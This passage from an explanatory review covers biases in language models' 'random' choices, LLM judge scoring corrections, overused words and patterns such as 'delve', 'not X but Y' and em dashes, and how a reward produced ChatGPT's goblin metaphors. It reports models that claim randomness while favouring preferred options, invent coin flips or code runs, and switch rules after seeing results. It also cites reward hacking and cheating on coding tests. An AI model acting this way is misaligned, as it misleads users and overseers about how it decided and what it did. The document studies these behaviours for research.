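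Tuned models partly fit Kubovy and Psotka's account. They avoid endpoints, and in the range from 1 to 100 they favor odd numbers in 27 of 33 combinations. But they don't avoid midpoints, since they prefer 3 in the range from 1 to 5. The account doesn't cover round numbers, but Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices. The survey suggests that people too misjudge which numbers are popular. When asked which number others would choose least, participants named 73 and 37, which were popular choices.

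Models may have learned these habits from text written by people, but Ansari did not test this. Word frequency is a poor explanation. Coronado-Blázquez points out that 1 is the most common leading digit in ordinary text, yet the models rarely chose it, except for Gemini 2.0 in Japanese. Imitation of people also doesn't explain why the answers are so concentrated, because base models learn from human writing and choose much more evenly than tuned models do.

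A survey of many people isn't quite comparable with repeated calls to one model. A person who is asked for a second random number remembers the first, while a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. A later section covers B-score, a method that shows models their earlier answers.

### What models say about their random numbers

Neither Ansari nor Coronado-Blázquez asked models to predict their own favorites. But some of the models Coronado-Blázquez tested added comments to their answers, even though the prompt asked for only a number. Microsoft's Phi-4 sometimes wrote that an AI model can't generate random numbers, and sometimes that its number was random and would differ with each request. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 about 80% of the time.

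DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, sometimes produced very long text before choosing a number. In more than 60% of the calls, it suggested using a Python random number function. It could not run code, but it often wrote that it had and gave a result. In about 30% of the calls, it used personal details, such as a birthday on the 15th of the month. It often reached one number in its reasoning and then gave another as its answer.

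In one case, DeepSeek-R1 proposed flipping a coin seven times and reading the results as a binary number from 0 to 127. It would add 1 to any result up to 99 and subtract 28 from anything higher. Its reasoning wrongly described this as a one-to-one mapping. Results from 100 to 127 become numbers from 72 to 99, which smaller results already produce, so those 28 numbers are twice as likely as the rest. The model then made up seven coin flips and arrived at 74. Even a fair method would not have helped, because the model was still choosing the flips itself.

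Jang and colleagues show that a model can describe a distribution without being able to follow it. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, but it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when the model chose one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution.

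This contrast is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem, since the prompt already contained the percentages. In a harder test, the model estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its direct estimates differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person at a time. So its direct estimates captured something about the population that its individual answers did not. But the model described a target in the first test and other people's opinions in the second, not its own tendency to repeat one answer.

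Models' claims to be choosing randomly are also unreliable when the options aren't numbers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of methods for measuring social bias, examined cases in which models had to choose between options and said they were choosing randomly. Most models still favored the same option across two versions of the prompt. Telling them to answer at random made little difference.

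### Choosing activities at random

The leisure experiment by Betley and colleagues tests whether a model's supposedly random choices follow its stated preferences. The researchers listed 100 things a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles. All were legal for adults in California, but they ranged from visiting an observatory to hunting bears and attending political rallies. Each model scored every activity from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking). The researchers asked for each score 20 times, using five wordings, and averaged the results.

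In new conversations, the models then saw 10,000 pairs drawn from the list. The user explained that the friends couldn't agree and wanted an outsider to pick one of the two activities completely at random. The researchers calculated how often a model picked each activity when it was offered, and correlated that rate with the activity's average score. A model that ignored its preferences would have a correlation near 0.

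The experiment had three versions. In one, the model had no tools; in another, it could look up the current time in seconds to six decimal places; and in the third, it could flip a fair coin. Either tool allows a fair choice if the model decides beforehand what each result will mean. For example, it could pick option 1 if the last digit of the time is even and option 2 if it is odd.

| Model and reasoning setting | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
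|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The coin removed most or all of the bias. None of the correlations in that column, including GPT-5.5's, is clearly different from 0. GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time, but the clock helped much less than the coin because models often chose their rule after seeing the time.

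In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had scored at 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had scored at 20.5. In one run, it looked at the time and then decided that an even number meant option 1, the mountain. In another run, the same rule would have selected the nightclub, so the model used a different rule and picked the mountain again. Occasionally a model set a rule in advance and changed it after seeing an unwelcome result. A coin leaves less room for adjusting the rule because heads for option 1 and tails for option 2 is an obvious default.

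At their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias toward preferred activities, even without tools. At lower settings they often skipped the chain of thought, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Betley and colleagues found about the same bias in Opus 4.8's answers with and without reasoning. More extensive reasoning may help the model correct for its preferences.

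The experiment measures only whether preferences influence the choice, so a correlation of 0 doesn't prove that the choices were random. A model that always picked option 1 would also score about 0, because the order of the activities would be unrelated to the model's preferences.

The models' non-random picks may have reflected what they judged to be better for the user, such as safer activities, rather than what they themselves preferred. Betley and colleagues therefore asked for a second set of scores, for how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. GPT-5.5's choices correlated with these scores at 0.80, almost as strongly as with its own preferences. Once the researchers controlled for the other score, preferences predicted the choices better for most of the biased models, but welfare predicted them better for Opus 4.8.

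### How the experiment measures denial

To estimate how many claims of randomness were false, Betley and colleagues used the same method as for the giraffe question. Let *p* be the share of picks that went to the activity with the higher score, and *b* the share of picks that were biased. Biased picks always go to the preferred activity, and the others do so half the time:

*p* = *b* + ½(1 − *b*), so *b* = 2(*p* − 0.5)

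An LLM judge then sorted the reasoning texts into three groups. In an admission, the model writes that it chose the option it preferred. In a caveat, it writes that a language model can't be truly random but tries anyway. In a denial, it presents the choice as random. The denials also include a few texts that don't indicate how the model chose. Where a model wrote no reasoning, the researchers used its reply to the user instead.

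Suppose that in 100 picks, a model chooses its preferred activity 80 times. The formula gives 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, so 60 of those 80 picks were biased and the other 20 happened by chance. Suppose the reasoning for the 80 picks contains 10 admissions, 25 caveats and 45 denials. The method assigns the admissions and caveats to biased picks first, which accounts for 35 of the 60. The remaining 25 biased picks must have come with denials, so at least 25 denials were false.

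This result depends on what counts as a biased pick. In the example, a fair model would have chosen the preferred activity 50 times, so one could argue that bias changed only 30 picks. The admissions and caveats could account for all 30, leaving no proven false denials. Betley and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the bias would have to affect only the picks that would otherwise have gone the other way. Changing the rule after seeing the clock comes close to that pattern. But if a model would have changed its rule after any unwelcome result, its pick was not random even when the original rule gave the preferred activity, and the larger estimate includes those picks.

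By this measure, models rarely admitted the bias. Most biased picks came with a claim of randomness or a caveat. Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning contained more caveats than the summaries, but the researchers could not attribute any of the bias to admissions.

In one raw chain of thought, Opus 4.8 had to choose between pier fishing, which it had scored at 53.25, and a trip to a bullfight, which it had scored at 15.5. It wrote that bullfighting was cruel, but also that secretly rigging the choice would be dishonest. It announced several imaginary coin flips and wrote, "I keep gravitating to 1 which suggests bias". It then picked option 1, the fishing, and presented the choice to the user as random. The researchers selected this example for its visible conflict, so it may not be typical.

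Models disclosed even less in their replies to users than in their reasoning. Betley and colleagues found many cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately choosing one option, then suggested in its reply that the choice was random. In another selected example, Opus 4.8 picked a sunset drive over bear hunting and told the user that a "fair mental coin" had landed on tails.

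A model can therefore state a preference and still deny that it influenced its choice. The scores GPT-5.5 gave when asked predicted its later picks well, so they were informative about what it liked, but its explanation of how it made those picks was not informative. The model doesn't see its earlier scores when it chooses, but it can produce similar ones whenever asked. A later section considers why models deny the influence. They may be unable to detect it, or training may have discouraged them from admitting it.

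### Number preferences in judges' scores

LLM judges often give numerical scores, such as 4 out of 5, so a preference for certain numbers could affect their grades. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tested whether asking models for random numbers could reveal this preference and help correct it. They asked five open models for random numbers within the range of a scoring scale and recorded the probability of each number. They call each model's distribution its latent number bias.

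When the model later grades a text, the method lowers the probability of numbers the model favors and raises the probability of those it avoids. At full strength, the method multiplies each score's probability by that number's fair share, divides it by the probability the model gives that number when asked to pick one at random, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model judge using a scale from 1 to 5 gives a summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. When asked for random numbers from the same scale, the model outputs 4 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.1. In a fair choice, each number would have probability 0.2. The correction therefore halves the weight of the 4, to 0.3, and doubles the weight of the 3, to 0.8. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.27 for a 4 and 0.73 for a 3. Asato and colleagues adjusted the strength of the correction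 for each task using examples with known human scores.

Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model built for grading, favored high numbers, Gemma 2 9B favored both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B often chose 1. This seems to conflict with Ansari's finding that tuned models avoid endpoints, especially since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in method may explain the conflict, since Asato and colleagues used many wordings of the request, mostly with ranges that started at 0, and did not include a stop factor.

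The preferences also changed when the grading instructions came before the request for a random number. Correcting for these changed preferences usually worked better, which suggests that a model doesn't have the same favorite numbers in every task.

The correction improved agreement with human scores on three of the four tasks. On the task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, the average rank correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose by about 0.02. An older correction, which measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did slightly better on one of the three tasks.

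The correction had little effect on the fourth task, grading the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3, although humans most often gave a 4. These models did not favor 3 when choosing at random, so the correction made them even more likely to give it.

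## Overused words and sentence patterns

Writing involves many choices with no clearly best option, such as whether results "show" or "underscore" something, or whether to separate two thoughts with a comma, a dash or a full stop. Language models make these choices differently from people and from one another. *Idiosyncrasies in large language models* describes a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. The cues were mainly how often each chatbot used particular words, and they persisted when another model rewrote or translated the text.

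Some differences between models are stylistic. In a set of answers that Scientific American compared, Gemini wrote "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT only 25 times, because ChatGPT more often wrote "glucose." Models also share many habits. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

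The vocabulary of language models has spread into text that people publish under their own names. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) traced it through 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The method comes from research on excess deaths, which compares the deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years.

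For each word, let *p* be the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it. Let *q* be the share expected from extending the trend of 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect. The gap *p* − *q* is useful for finding common words with excess use, and the ratio *p*/*q* is useful for finding rare ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" had a much smaller ratio but a gap of 5.2 percentage points.

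New topics also change vocabulary. In 2021, the method found 190 excess words, nearly all related to COVID, such as "remdesivir." In 2024, it found 454. Almost all of these were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that would fit a paper on any subject.

If models caused the excess, the gap for "potential" implies that authors used one on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably," gave 13.4. They averaged the two to estimate that authors used a model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The figure was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, but native English speakers may just be better at deleting the words that models overuse.

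The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why the gap falls short. Let *a* be the share of texts written with a model's help, and *m* the share of those texts that contain a marker word. Then

*p* = (1 − *a*)*q* + *am*, so *a* = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)

Nobody knows what share of model-assisted abstracts contain a given word, but it can't exceed 100%. The share of abstracts that are model-assisted is therefore at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of all abstracts that contain the word and *q* is the share expected without models. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in the researchers' collection contained "these," compared with an expected 33%, so the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The researchers then looked for groups of words that nearly every model-assisted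 text would contain, which brings the minimum close to the true value. They estimate that authors used a model on 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December figure was 89%.

Both methods assume that human vocabulary would otherwise have continued on its earlier path. But people may have picked up the new words from reading model text, or begun to avoid them. Authors also edit model output, so published abstracts are only indirect evidence of how models write.

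### Testing preference tuning as the cause

Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, found no evidence that a model's architecture or its pretraining data caused the overuse. They then tested preference tuning as a possible cause in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, continue each first half. Each version produced more than two million words. The table gives some of the largest increases, in uses per million words.

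| Word | Base version | Tuned version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages are imprecise. The base version used "nuanced" only once or twice in the whole experiment (0.6 per million), so one more use would have changed the percentage greatly. But the tuned version used it roughly a hundred times, which is unlikely to be chance. The result for "radar" is probably an accident of the sample, since a few of the abstracts were about radar.

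Tuning also moved the model away from human writing. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those words more often than the scientists did in the real second halves.

Juzek and Ward next tested whether people prefer text containing these words. They gave each word a score based on its increase:

score = (1/1000) × 100 × (tuned rate − base rate)/base rate

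"Nuanced" scores 8.34 and "underscore" 2.83, while "of," which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so "underscore" and "nuanced" add 11.17 points to the sentence "These findings underscore a nuanced relationship."

For each of 50 further abstracts, the tuned Llama wrote 500 versions from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that contained any of 21 notorious words, such as "delve," or were too long or too short. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs that differed most. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, though their lengths were almost the same.

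Most of the 400 raters were in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. They chose the word-heavy version over the plainer one 52.4% of the time. With 4,039 usable ratings, a preference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A rater with a 52.4% leaning would never notice it, but preference tuning combines many thousands of ratings. Meta tuned Llama 3 with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In theory, if raters choose one kind of answer over another with probability *p*, this method multiplies the model's odds of writing the preferred kind by

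(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. For *p* = 0.524 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. Three rounds of training, each starting from the previous result, would raise them about 18-fold if the raters' leaning stayed the same. Real training is messier than this, and Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings to see whether the habit would appear.

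One of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced," the word with the largest increase, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out. By 2025, raters may also have learned to associate it with chatbots, and Meta's raters would have had less chance to make that association.

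The study can't rule out other causes. It covers one small model family, and the tuned Llama had also had safety training and fine-tuning on examples. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that these stages cause words to be overused. But fine-tuning on examples made random choices less uniform in the OLMo-2 models discussed earlier, before preference tuning began, so it could affect word choice too. The abstracts with more of the overused words may also have differed in sentence structure. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. They consider that normal for online studies, but paid raters who skim may judge text differently from the careful participants who remained.

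Broader evidence suggests that post-training affects style, whichever stage is responsible. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that, in English and Czech texts, base models generally matched the style of each genre better than tuned models did.

### "Not X, but Y"

Models repeat sentence patterns as well as words. In the best-known pattern, the model rejects one description to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a study by Druck and colleagues, who compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine models wrote on matching topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing at about 12 times the human rate. That count included ordinary expressions such as "rather than" and "does not."

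A contrast can be useful, so a high count alone doesn't prove misuse. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same pattern in Mandarin, therefore examines whether it suits the context. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, compares models with people writing in the same genre. (Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect.) The index for a genre *g* is

EI = *D*/*H*

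where *D* is the number of such constructions per 10,000 words of model text in genre *g*, and *H* is the same rate for human text. An index of 1 means that models use the pattern as often as people do. Boggia measured three sizes of Claude together.

| Genre | Human rate | Model rate | Index | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
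| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The models seem to overuse the pattern in speeches and underuse it in informal answers, but neither result is significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. With seven independent tests, there is a 30% chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 even if models and people write alike, so a strict correction would require a value below about 0.007. The human speeches also came from figures such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so the difference in speeches may partly reflect the rhetorical style of their time.

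Counting errors may matter even more. When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of the constructions it flagged in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. Nobody has done the same for the English version. If it made the same errors, the rates for informal answers would fall to about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for models, so the apparent underuse by models would nearly vanish, and the gap in oratory would grow.

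### Turning the pattern down

Boggia also tried to reduce the pattern in Italian, where the same three Claude models used it heavily. A one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern cut its rate from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. The drop in promotional text, from 32.3 to 16.8, could be due to chance.

The averages in speeches and essays ended up close to Boggia's rough human rates of 14 and 12, but no model matched those rates by design. The two larger models stopped using the pattern, while the smallest only halved its use.

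An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed, gives finer control. Boggia first trained one for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by preference tuning on pairs of emphatic and plain answers. It learned to rank the pairs correctly, but the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9. A second adapter, trained to imitate 797 plain answers, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

Running the second adapter at partial strength produced rates between these extremes. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3, about the same as the human rate. But at one-quarter strength, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so the right setting has to be found by testing. Boggia's tests were small and did not formally check whether the adapter changed the meaning of the text.

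Instructions to avoid clichés don't remove every overused pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that the stock phrases that open sentences in generated stories repeat much as characters' names do. The instructions mostly left these phrases in place, and in one case their concentration rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

### Em dashes

The em dash, or long dash, has become an informal sign of AI writing. Most keyboards have no key for it, so people often need extra steps to type one, whereas a model produces it as easily as a comma. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. Four of them also wrote essays under an instruction not to use markdown, the typed symbols that produce headings and bullet points, and separately under an instruction to use neither markdown nor em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

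| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people had an average em dash rate of 3.23, but they ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. The differences between models are more informative. Two Llama models used no em dashes, and GPT-5.4 used far fewer than the older GPT-4.1.

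Freeburg proposes that models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses this tendency. The differences between companies suggest that post-training matters, but there is little evidence that the tendency comes from markdown. A base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, while its tuned version wrote none. The base model can therefore use em dashes, but it used them at a rate well below the human average.

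Em dashes are also becoming more common in published text. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports one in congressional press releases. In a sample of 490,000 web pages, Pew Research Center found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Typical AI vocabulary more than doubled in frequency over the same period but dipped slightly at the end, while em dashes kept rising.

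### What models report about their own writing

No published study appears to have asked models which words or punctuation marks they overuse and checked the replies against counts of their output. As with position bias, a model would show little self-knowledge by admitting to the habit in general terms. People have complained about "delve" and em dashes for years, so a model that lists them may only be repeating those complaints.

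Llama 3.3 70B would make a good test because it wrote no em dashes in Freeburg's essays. If it reported overusing them, the report would be false, even if it sounded familiar. The tuned Llama 3.2 could test the opposite case. Few people complain about "firstly" or "generalizability," so if the model named those words, that would be better evidence that it has information about its own writing. Researchers would still need to check that a different model couldn't guess the same words.

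*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared the probabilities that 21 open models gave to pieces of text with their answers to direct questions about the text, on subjects including grammar. To count as introspection, a model's answers had to predict its own probabilities better than another model with nearly identical knowledge would, and the models' answers did not. Those probabilities determine which words a model writes, so the result gives little reason to expect models to report accurately on their own vocabulary.

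Models do much better when they are given a text to examine. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the source of unlabeled texts and explain their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It cited specific habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes in news articles and GPT's omission of the comma before "and" in a list.

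Opus 5.5 was much worse at naming the exact model. It was right about half the time for three models released before mid-2025, but never for any of the 24 models from 2026. When it and the other strong models in the study were wrong, they usually named an older model from the same company. Their knowledge of each company's style may therefore come largely from earlier models' writing and from what people have written about it. A new model asked about its habits could then describe its predecessors' habits instead, including some that its developer has since trained away.

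## How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

Researchers outside an AI company usually have to infer the cause of an overused word from the finished model. OpenAI was able to search its own training records to learn how ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and it published its findings in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### How people noticed

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI gives these increases without the underlying rates, so it isn't clear how many answers contained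 either word. The company wasn't worried about the increases at the time.

A single mention of a goblin could pass for a harmless joke. A commenter on Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* points out that people have blamed gremlins for technical faults since the Second World War.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* cites users who complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation." Users could not tell why. In the Hacker News discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter guessed that the model had learned to use such metaphors to describe messy systems compactly.

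### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI found its main clue in a feature that lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality's system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response from the other settings.

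OpenAI reasoned that if the word had just become popular online, its use would have spread more evenly. But the clustering doesn't prove that training was responsible, because the prompt itself encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

Mentions of goblins kept rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers within a task kept differences between tasks from skewing the result, as they could if fantasy stories both mentioned more goblins and earned higher scores. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out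 because it scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

A reward that ignored the words would favor those answers in about half the datasets. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. With 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16, and a reward that ignored the words would favor those answers in 16 or more about once in 75 tries. OpenAI also doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

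The comparison also does not isolate the word. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward may reflect that playfulness rather than the word. Scoring the same answer with and without the word, for example by replacing "goblin" with "bug", could separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test.

It's also unclear why the reward favored these answers. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), the computer scientist Christoph Riedl attributes the habit to training on human feedback. Juzek and Ward found that raters can slightly prefer certain words, but OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings shaped this reward.

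A controlled experiment shows that a reward with a preference for certain words can create a habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B with an LLM judge and deliberately added a bias to the score:

reward = quality score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains the favored feature and 0 otherwise. When the feature was a set of specific words, the model learned to exploit it on both of the datasets they used. The total reward kept rising while the quality score stalled or fell.

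A model seems to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already appears in good answers. Wang and colleagues found that, on instruction-following tasks, a model began exploiting favored words at about training step 116 and a bias toward self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the odds of finding the favored words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of finding self-praise were only 0.53 times as high. Creature metaphors probably resemble the favored words in this respect, since they fit the playful answers that the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage.

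### Spreading beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading to other answers, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with every prompt, so training under one prompt can affect its answers under all of them. If that training makes a word more likely in general, it multiplies the word's odds by about the same factor under every prompt.

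Suppose training multiplies the odds of "goblin" by four, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the word originally appeared in 2% of answers with the prompt and 0.02% without it, those rates would rise to about 7.5% and 0.08%. If the model had learned to mention goblins more often only when told to be nerdy, the rate without the prompt would have stayed at 0.02%.

The pattern is less even in the live product. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Northeastern Global News, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881.4% (about 40-fold) for the Nerdy personality, 737.3% for Quirky and 452.9% for Cynical. They changed little or fell slightly for Professional and Efficient. Prompts that ask for businesslike answers may hide the habit, and mentions also depend on what users ask about.

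A later experiment suggests that the order of training affects how far such a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They trained the models under the default prompt, under another prompt, or first under the default prompt and then under the other. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the other prompt.

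| Training | Mentions under the different prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Different prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then different prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the different prompt alone barely changed answers under other prompts. The same was true when the prompt was copied from the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A model trained only with that sentence mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with it than with other prompts. But once a model had been trained to mention goblins under the default prompt, further training under another prompt made it mention them more often under every prompt.

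The Nerdy reward alone might therefore not have spread the habit so widely. Ordinary training examples containing creature words, which OpenAI did find, could have helped. But Zhao and colleagues had their models imitate text that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only sometimes favored mentioning one.

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit without any such examples. In another of their experiments, a model learned to cheat on coding tests under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated on 49.8% of held-out problems under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

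### From one model's answers to the next model's training

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit and pass it to later models. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers happen to mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers for fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention creatures.

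Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers mention a goblin, and developers keep the 100 with the highest scores to train the next model. If goblin answers are three times as likely as the average answer to be kept, three of the 100 will mention a goblin, which raises the share from 1% to 3%. If the next model reproduces that share and the developers repeat the process, it reaches 9%. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose its examples, but any selection that used the Nerdy reward would have had this kind of effect.

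GPT-5.5 also had the habit because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin." It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

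OpenAI doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples. The model may also have trained on the faulty reward, since OpenAI had not yet discovered the problem. OpenAI could separate these causes by training one version without the reward and another without the examples, but reports no such experiment.

Outsiders can't repeat the investigation, because only OpenAI has the reward signals, the training answers and the full usage data. The company also chose which figures to publish, and presenting the episode as a mystery it solved reflects well on its researchers. The habit itself is easier to confirm. Slashdot relays a Wall Street Journal report in which one user, Barron Roth, counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins. In one of them, the model called a flaw in Roth's code a "classic little goblin."

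### Removing the cause and suppressing the symptom

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. This removed the setting that produced most of the mentions but didn't change what the model had learned. If every Nerdy response had come from the other settings and mentioned goblins at their average rate, about 34% of the mentions would have remained.

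Two other changes addressed the cause. OpenAI removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered training data containing those words so that later models would have fewer examples to imitate. But such a filter removes only the words that people have already identified. If the same reward had also encouraged an odd phrase that nobody had noticed, examples of it would have stayed in the data.

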